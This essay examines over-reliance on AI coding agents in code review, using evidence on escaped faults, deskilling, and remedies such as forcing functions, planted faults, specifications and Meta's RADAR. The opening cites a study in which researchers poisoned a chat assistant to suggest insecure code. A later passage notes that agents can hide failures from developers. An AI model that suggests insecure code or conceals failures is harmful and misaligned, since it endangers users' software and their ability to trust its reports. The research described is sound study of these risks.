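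*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 30 professional developers. Some used a chat assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest insecure code, and they were more likely to include insecure code in their work than those who used a code-completion tool or no tool. This is closer to over-reliance by experts, although a professional developer isn't necessarily a security expert, and few people had much practice with such assistants at the time.

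Both experiments used models that are very old. More recent evidence from real projects is mixed. Security smells were rarer in agents' pull requests than in people's overall, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that the rate ranged from 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests to 9.5% of Claude Code's, which is about twice the human rate. A smell is only a warning sign, and an agent that does more work on logins and passwords will trigger more of them. These figures also measure what the agents wrote, not whether professionals would accept an insecure change, which would still need an experiment.

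### More code can mean more escaped faults

The number of faults that get through depends on how much code there is as well as how good it is. If a team receives N changes a week, a share p of them is faulty, and reviewers find a share d of the faults, then

escaped faults per week = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a team used to review 20 changes a week, of which 5% were faulty, and its reviewers found 60% of the faults. With agents, it receives 200 changes a week. Only 1% are faulty, but the reviewers are in more of a hurry and the remaining faults are subtler, so they find only 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

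| | Before agents | With agents | With agents, if detection had stayed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Share faulty | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Faults arriving per week | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Faults escaping per week | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Escaped faults per 100 changes | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Each change is now much safer, even with weaker review, but four times as many faults reach customers each week. This is because the volume of changes rose tenfold while the code improved only fivefold, and the reviewers' miss rate doubled from 40% to 80%. Keeping detection at 60% would halve the number of escaped faults, but there would still be twice as many as before agents. To get back to 0.4 a week, reviewers would have to find 80% of the faults, compared with the 60% they found when they had a tenth as many changes to read.

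Detection could easily fall this far if the team doesn't set aside more time for review. Reviewing 20 changes at 15 minutes each takes 5 hours. If the team has to review 200 changes in the same 5 hours, each one gets a minute and a half.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' attention is being stretched in this way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people left fewer review comments per line. The rate of comments per line was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

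Some experts at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam is qualified to check the code and mostly doesn't, but his statement doesn't show how many faults got through or whether reading the code would have been worth the time.

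In the invented example, whether the team is over-relying on its agents depends on how much time it loses to each fault that escapes review. Giving all 200 changes a full 15-minute review would take 50 hours a week instead of 5, and would catch 0.8 more faults. If each escaped fault loses the team 40 hours, the extra 45 hours of review would save only 32, so the team is better off with the quick review. If each one loses 400 hours, as it might in the billing system, the extra review would save 320 hours. The team would then be over-relying on its agents, even though each change it releases is less likely to contain a fault than when people wrote the code.

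## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to catch its mistakes?

A team that spends a minute and a half reviewing each of an agent's changes may be making a sensible choice in the short term but weaken its ability to review code later. Recognising a fault takes knowledge of how code goes wrong, and programmers have usually kept that knowledge up by writing and debugging code themselves. If agents do that work, programmers may get worse at reviewing just as review becomes most of their job. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less about new material when AI does the work for them. The evidence that established experts lose skills they already have is much weaker, and almost none of it comes from programmers.

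### An old argument about automation

The argument goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial control systems. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and to take over or call for help when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the failure requires cognitive skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. But skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may have lost some of that control. The operator also has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which may take more skill than normal running, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out.

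The argument applies less strongly to programming than to running a chemical plant. A reviewer rarely has to take over within seconds, and someone who reads an agent's code closely every day still exercises much of what they know, whereas watching a dial gives an operator little practice at controlling a valve. The effect on a reviewer's skill therefore depends largely on how closely they read and how much of their ability comes from writing and debugging code.

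### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this question in a randomised trial for Anthropic. They gave 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

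Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members ran out of time before finishing the second task.

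The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups practiced reading code, but those without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to resolve them on their own. If so, reading an agent's code may not be enough to maintain debugging skill. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance, and the quiz was short.

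Scores also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
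| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested or more able. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

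Other trials suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. The review also covers trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

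All of these trials tested learning, so they can't show whether experts lose what they already know. But experience didn't seem to protect people from learning less with AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 29 of the 52 participants had been coding for at least seven years (although Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior"), and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

This matters for experts because their field keeps changing. If the billing maintainer's company switches to a new payment provider and an agent writes all the code that connects to it, the maintainer may never learn enough about the provider to review that code well.

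### How well people know code they wrote with AI

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 69 people on code they had just produced. The participants were 47 students, 8 software engineering researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. The researchers and professionals wrote a program to manage a list of gift ideas and added features to a Snake game.

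After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about each participant's code, such as where the program performed a certain check or why the participant had chosen a particular approach. Participants had 20 minutes to answer. They could look back at the code but couldn't use AI.

| Median result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the task, out of 100 | 84 | 35 |
| Questions answered correctly | 87.5% | 100% |

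People knew their AI-assisted code less well, but the difference was modest. AI lowered the chance of answering a question about the code correctly by about 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11), after adjusting for the task, the person's experience, the amount of code and several other factors. The drop was much larger among master's students writing a set of tests, the task on which AI helped most. They averaged 55% with AI and 93% without.

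Among the professionals and researchers, the odds of a correct answer were also lower, by an estimated 45%. But this group had only 22 people, and the interval runs from 83% lower to 79% higher, so the experiment provides very little evidence about experts.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured developers' mental models of one program, which is narrower than measuring their skill. A developer who lacks a mental model of one program can still be as good as ever at debugging others. The researchers also asked their questions straight after the task, and they call for research on longer-term effects.

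### Experienced doctors with and without AI

The nearest evidence on established experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

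| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-percentage-point fall in adenoma detection in examinations without AI has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, but they couldn't adjust for every other difference between the patients or for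 all the effects of a busier clinic.

The bottom row of the table is a reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI running, or something unrelated to AI had lowered everyone's detection rate.

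Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they could presumably recover much faster than if they had lost the ability itself.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. The odds of finding one could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher in the last period than in the first. A small loss of skill is therefore possible, but probably not one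 as large as the Polish estimate.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. Programmers are more like the Polish doctors, since most have no plans to give up their assistants.

People can forget how to do a task if they go much longer without doing it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they couldn't remember how to do several routine tasks. This finding doesn't show whether they would still have noticed a wrong figure.

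*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been using it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their work was more often either good or poor. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts. If so, delegating some work might even improve an expert's judgement.

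### Programmers followed over time

No published study seems to have tested how well experienced professional programmers debug or review code without AI before and after long use of it, though two studies come close.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. Most (82%) said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards directing, evaluating and correcting AI. This supports the premise that programmers are getting less practice at writing code. It doesn't show that their skills have declined, because the survey recorded only people's impressions. The survey included questions about skill development, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

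Yao measured performance, but in competitive programmers, using data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would tend to leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries to fix bugs.

After ChatGPT's release, users with a stronger pattern improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had qualified for either of two major contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, teams whose members had shifted further towards the pattern scored somewhat higher, though the evidence is borderline. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without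 AI select people who use it alongside their own practice and screen out those who use it as a replacement for practice.

The Codeforces result is hard to interpret because the site's contests are unsupervised, and a user's rating may partly reflect AI help during a contest. The result also measures how fast people improve relative to others, so it can't show whether an experienced professional is losing skill.

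Some developers say relying on AI has weakened their coding skills. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), an engineer with more than a decade of coding experience, describes trying a simple coding test and giving up. Malouf could have explained or even taught the solution, but couldn't write it in Java. This is one person's account, with no earlier test for comparison, and plenty of engineers were rusty at such exercises before AI. The account also suggests that the knowledge a reviewer needs most may outlast the ability to write code from memory.

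### Would the lost skills still matter?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Martin-Lopez and colleagues think it plausible that agents will take over much of debugging and maintenance, so that developers need less detailed knowledge of the code, but they expect human oversight to remain central. Yao grants that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that this reasoning fails for the tasks where AI is weakest.

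Both positions can be right about different faults. Let a be the share of faults that tests, AI reviewers and other checks catch, and h the share of the remaining faults that a human reviewer finds. The share that escapes is then

(1 − a) × (1 − h)

Suppose the reviewer's skill declines enough to halve h. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Other checks catch (a) | Reviewer finds, of the rest (h) | Faults that escape |
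|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Reviewer's skill declines | 40% | 30% | 42% |
| Skill declines, but other checks improve | 80% | 30% | 14% |

Better checks can more than make up for a weaker reviewer. In this example, the checks would have to catch about two-thirds of all faults to break even. But that average includes faults that only a person can catch. If no test or AI reviewer has any record that last year's invoices are closed, the checks cannot catch the billing mistake, however good the tools become. For such faults, the reviewer's decline raises the share missed from 40% to 70%.

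The maintainer could probably forget how to write a loop from memory without much harm. But they need to remember the rule about closed invoices and follow the agent's code well enough to see which invoices it changes. Nobody has measured whether long use of agents weakens this ability to follow code.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning experienced programmers either to delegate nearly all their coding to AI for a year or to keep writing some of it by hand. Before and after that year, both groups would look for deliberately inserted bugs in their own projects without using AI. If the delegating group did worse but recovered after a few days of practice, the problem would be being out of practice or not trying hard enough, more than lost expertise.

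The researchers would also have to count the serious faults that reached customers with all the usual checks running. If the delegating group found fewer injected faults but the number of serious faults reaching customers didn't rise, the team could do without the lost skill. If more faults that took local knowledge to catch reached customers, the other checks hadn't replaced that skill.

Such a trial would be hard to run. Many developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI during a session of about an hour used it anyway.

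## What reduces over-reliance, and what does it cost?

Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies had helped with the problems AI creates in code review. The developers offered strategies for every major problem, including the volume of AI-written code, except over-reliance. Their favourite strategy for code review in general was for authors to check their own changes, by hand or with an AI tool, before asking a colleague to review them. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether this catches more faults.

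Researchers have proposed more direct remedies, but have tested few of them on programmers.

| Remedy | Problem it targets | Evidence from programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's | Automation bias, anchoring | Proposed only; tested on other decisions |
| Rotate reviewers, audit long runs of approvals | Habituation | Proposed only |
| Plant known faults in daily work | Habituation, overconfidence | Proposed only; used in experiments to measure detection |
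| Write rules down as tests | Knowledge that AI lacks and people forget | Small tests on AI reviewers, not on people |
| Replace routine prompts with automated checks | Habituation | One company's experiment |
| Send only risky changes to people | Workload | In use at Meta, without a randomised comparison |
| Highlight doubtful code | Misdirected attention | One small experiment, with no clear gain in accuracy |

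### Committing to an answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. It might hide the answer until they have given their own, or make them wait. Jarmak describes the best-known test, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which had 199 participants. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it, while explanations from the AI didn't reduce it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, so a team that kept only the forcing functions its developers liked would tend to drop the ones that work.

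For the billing change, the maintainer could write down which records the agent may alter before opening its edits. "Closed invoices must stay as they are" takes a few seconds to write, and the loop over every invoice would then clearly break a written rule. Review questions have to be specific. Jarmak points out that people can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box, but they have to look at the change to say which access rule changed and which test shows that it still holds.

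People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still be swayed by it when it's wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 cases, always giving their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and learning the right answer afterwards. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and differed from their own, they switched to it 26% of the time when their trust in the AI was high, and 8% of the time when their trust was lower.

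The evidence for programmers is thinner. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers using coding agents concentrated on whether the code worked in the normal case and rarely analysed the rest. The study suggests forcing functions as a remedy but didn't test them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is closer to agent use because it concerns the plans an AI proposes before it starts work, but the task was writing prose. Its review of earlier research describes the same trade-off Buçinca's team found, in which people made better decisions but disliked using the tool.

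The checking rule roughly shows where a forcing step is worth the time. Suppose the step takes five minutes and 2% of changes are faulty. If a missed fault would lose 400 hours, the step saves as much time as it takes when it raises the share of faults found by just over 1 percentage point. If a missed fault would lose 10 hours, it would have to raise that share by about 42 points, which is hardly plausible. Using the step on every change would mostly waste time and teach people to type something meaningless to get past it.

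Jarmak suggests choosing when to add a forcing step, as well as which changes to add it to. In a study of 20 programmers by Barke and colleagues, people who already knew what they wanted used the assistant to go faster and checked its suggestions lightly, while those still looking for an approach compared and revised suggestions more actively. A forcing step should therefore help more when programmers already know what they want, as experts working on familiar code usually do. But Barke's participants were accepting short suggestions, and nobody has shown that the distinction applies when an agent changes a dozen files.

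Hiding an AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has made their own applies the same idea to anchoring. The software is easy to build, and *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes trials in which Meta did something similar with AI-written patches. No one has tested whether hiding comments leads people to find more faults. The earlier estimate from Yang and colleagues' figures suggests that it could add at most about 10 percentage points with a good AI reviewer. The drawback is that people will spend time finding problems the AI has already found.

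### Rotation, audits and planted faults

If reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals, a team could give an agent's changes to a different reviewer every few weeks. This is only a proposal, and someone new to the code takes longer to check a change and finds fewer faults. Rotation makes sense only among people who know the code, and a small team may have only one such person. Rotation may also fail to break the habit. If the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed had got used to the agents rather than the projects, moving them to a new project with the same agent wouldn't help.

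A team could also audit anyone who approves a long run of changes, though the run alone is weak evidence of over-reliance. If 2% of changes are faulty and a careful reviewer finds half of the faults, that reviewer will reject about 1% of changes and has a 61% chance of approving 50 in a row (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The auditor therefore has to reread the code. Those 50 changes contain half a missed fault on average, so a second reviewer who also finds half of the faults would find an average of 0.25 faults in 12.5 hours of work, at 15 minutes per change.

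Planting faults gives an answer sooner. Someone adds known errors to a few code changes, records which ones the reviewer finds and removes the rest before release. This gives a detection rate, which can't be calculated from ordinary records. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Writing 20 realistic faults might take five hours, and reviewing the changes takes several more.

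Planting faults might also make reviewers more attentive. It makes faults more common, which may be why the people in Yan's simulation were more alert than Anthropic's testers. It also lets reviewers learn what they missed, and such feedback may have helped participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. None of these experiments involved a team that planted faults in its own daily work. Such a team would also risk releasing a planted fault by accident, and its members may resent the test if managers use it to rank them.

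### Specifications, and the rules that AI reviewers can't see

An executable specification describes what the program must do and runs as a test. For the billing system, it might read, "Given an invoice that the accountants have closed, when the customer changes currency, then its amount stays the same." The agent's change would fail this test before anyone reviewed it.

Zietsman (March 2026) compared such specifications with AI reviewers in three small experiments. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and each AI reviewer examined every function five times without seeing the specification.

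The bugs in the first experiment were textbook errors, such as a search loop that stops too early, and Claude found all of them in every run. In the second experiment, the code broke conventions of particular trades, such as how to calculate insurance premiums. Claude found three of these bugs in all five runs, another in four runs, and one in none. The bug it never found was the method used to estimate interest rates between two known points. The code was tidy, and the method would have been correct outside the bond market. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the method correct.

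The third experiment used four AI reviewers and more obscure rules.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the "gas day" starts in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can't be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
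| Check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but that was close to guaranteed because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. A real team writes its tests without that knowledge and will leave some rules out. The AI reviewers' results are more informative, with detection rates ranging from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on whether the broken rule was visible in the code or familiar to the model.

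Small clues made a large difference. In the first run of the second experiment, comments in the code stated the correct conventions, which gave Claude something to check the code against, so Zietsman removed them and started again. In the third experiment, deleting one unused line cut Amazon Q's success on the gas-day bug from five runs out of five to two. Each experiment used only five functions, all chosen to test the hypothesis, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often AI reviewers miss bugs in ordinary work. Newer models may know more of these published rules, but they still won't know a rule that the accountants never wrote down.

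### Why a second AI may miss the same fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of faults get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same faults, 30% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

An AI reviewer's misses are likely to overlap with the coding agent's mistakes. Models from one company are trained on much the same data, so a rule missing from one is probably missing from another. Zietsman's fuel-reserve bug swapped the figures for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap and, in all five runs, gave the wrong figures as the official rule. A coding agent using the same wrong figures would write the bug, and the reviewer would approve it.

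Using a model from another company helps with some of these faults, as Gemini's success on the fuel rule shows, but it can't help when no model's training data contains the rule. Zietsman argues that without a record of what the code is supposed to do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. In the billing example, a loop that converts every invoice at the right rate would pass that check because it is consistent.

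The remedy is to write the rule where both AI systems and tests can use it. In Newman's survey, 40% of respondents had used or seen efforts to document unwritten knowledge about the code, and 19% ranked this among the two most helpful strategies. Writing specifications may be getting faster. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which AI drafted test scenarios from feature requests in under five minutes, which practitioners said often saved a full day per feature.

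Someone still has to check that the scenario states the right rule. If the billing agent writes a test from its own code, the test may well require old invoices to change, and a maintainer who approves the test without reading it has over-relied on the test instead of the code. Written rules can also cause under-reliance. Zietsman cites research by Jin and Chen in which models that compared code with plain-English requirements often rejected correct code. One developer told Newman's team that agents sometimes followed documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended.

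### Should people stop approving routine changes?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people, and that requiring human review of most changes is hard to defend on technical grounds. Some companies already work this way. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Evidence on habit supports part of this case. If people approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, their approval adds delay and a false sense of safety.

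*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest working example, a system called RADAR that lets some code changes through without a human reviewer. An AI-written change must come from an approved source and avoid certain protected code. It must then get a low enough score from a model that predicts which changes will cause trouble, and pass an AI code review. A person can still reject the change during a delay that follows. Some sources must also have gone 60 days without causing an incident. RADAR sends any change that fails a step to a person.

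RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. Their median time in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The lower revert and incident rates suggest that a company can identify a large group of changes where human review would prevent few further problems. They don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because Meta chose these changes for being safe. To test that, Meta would have to send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

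The case for keeping human reviewers is that they know the context of the code. According to Newman and colleagues, the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which makes a Linux-based operating system, require human review of every change for security and so that someone is responsible. Review also teaches people about the system. One of Newman's interviewees was reluctant to automate it because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product." If that developer stopped reviewing, they would gradually lose the knowledge of the product that makes their reviews useful.

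The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *The End of Code Review* would keep human review for lasting design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The billing change belongs in the last group, but an agent without information about closed invoices can't tell that it does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who decides which changes need human review, and how often they get it wrong. Deciding by the kind of change and its record, as RADAR partly does, seems safer than asking an AI system whether it has missed something.

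Permission prompts raise the same question on a smaller scale. Automated checks did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment but slightly worse in Yan's. They also block some harmless actions, which someone then has to deal with. Jarmak calculates that a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If a person has to review those, they may go back to approving without looking. Users do seem to scrutinise plans, so reviewing plans is a better use of that person's time.

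### What the assistant itself can do

An assistant could show which parts of its code are uncertain. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this on 30 employees of a large technology company, who each repaired three short programs written by an early OpenAI model. One program had highlights on the words to which the model had given the lowest probability, and another had highlights on the words that programmers were most likely to change. The third had no highlights.

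| | No highlights | Words the model was unsure of | Words people were likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Average share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlighting the code the model was uncertain about did not help. A model may be uncertain about a variable's name because many names would work, and show no uncertainty about a mistake. People worked faster when the code they were likely to edit was highlighted instead, but the differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance. Highlighting likely edits was also tested in close to a best case, because the researchers had predicted the edits by watching six other people repair the same code, which no real tool could do for new code.

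A tool that highlights one fault could easily make the rest of the code look safe. In one program, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass the tests but left it wrong in a rare case. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted the faulty version, compared with two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlight misled anyone.

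Meta's Spotlight tool directs attention in a similar way. *From Code Review to Code Critique* reports that at least one of Spotlight's top five choices identified a real problem in about 10% of the changes known to have one, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Someone who read only those five places would therefore have missed the known problem in about 90% of these changes. Spotlight may have found other problems that no reviewer had recorded, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for reading the whole change.

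Another tool in the same system looks more promising for the billing mistake. It summarises what the developer asked for, separately summarises what the code does, and compares the two. The maintainer asked for a choice of currency, but the code also recalculates old invoices, which the tool could flag as an unrequested change without knowing the accountants' rule. Developers who saw the tool's score brought their code somewhat closer to their original request than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use the new interface, and the statistical evidence is borderline. Meta also let some developers approve their own changes when these tools raised no concern. Developers reverted 0.33% of those changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones, although nobody had traced a defect to the self-approved changes.

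Srinivasan and Thomason had an assistant give reasons why its recommendation might be wrong when users' trust was high, and reasons in favour when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among doctors and members of the public. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance. Adapting the reasons to users' trust requires measuring it, and participants reported theirs after every question. The researchers couldn't estimate trust well from behaviour alone, and few programmers would put up with being asked about it 50 times a day.

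Plain reports of failure should help as well, since a developer can't act on a failure the agent has hidden. But an agent can report only the problems it detects. The billing agent has no failure or doubt to report, because the change works by the standards it applied. It could list its assumptions, including that existing invoices should follow the new currency, which the maintainer would probably object to at once. No published experiment seems to have shown that listing assumptions, or any other change in how an assistant reports its work, helps professional programmers find more faults. Rahman and colleagues list which evidence improves review of AI-written changes as a question for future research.

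### Dividing ten hours of review

The median developer in Newman's survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Suppose the billing maintainer has ten hours for 100 changes, and 2% of changes are faulty. Ten of them affect payments or invoices, where a missed fault would lose 400 hours. A missed fault in any of the other 90 would lose 10 hours. Suppose also that each 15 minutes of reading finds half of the faults that remain, so an hour finds about 94%. (These numbers are invented, and real faults are rarely so cooperative.)

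With no review, the average loss would be 98 hours a week, 80 of them from the ten high-loss changes. The middle column below shows how much of this loss the maintainer would prevent with each way of dividing the time.

| How the maintainer spends ten hours | Hours of loss prevented, if the sorting is right | Hours of loss prevented, if four high-loss changes are in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
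| 6 minutes on every change | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 60 minutes on each of the ten changes labelled high-loss | 75.0 | 45.8 |
| 45 minutes on each of those ten, and 15 minutes on ten others chosen at random | 71.0 | 45.4 |

Treating every change equally is by far the worst choice. If the sorting is right, the maintainer should approve the other 90 changes without reading them. A 15-minute check of one of them prevents an average loss of only 6 minutes, while even the fourth 15-minute check of a high-loss change prevents a loss of 30 minutes. A fifth would prevent a loss of 15 minutes, which is as long as the check takes, so there is no reason to spend more than an hour on a change.

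The last column is more realistic. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If the maintainer's sorting is about that good, it leaves four of the ten high-loss changes among the other 90 and labels four ordinary ones instead. Reading only the labelled changes then prevents much less, and setting aside 2.5 hours for a random sample of the rest has almost no downside by comparison.

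The maintainer can also use the sample to check whether the sorting works. They would come across a wrongly sorted high-loss change about once every two weeks, and could see that a change labelled "currency settings" alters invoices even if they found no fault in it. They could then correct the sorting rule and write the test for closed invoices.
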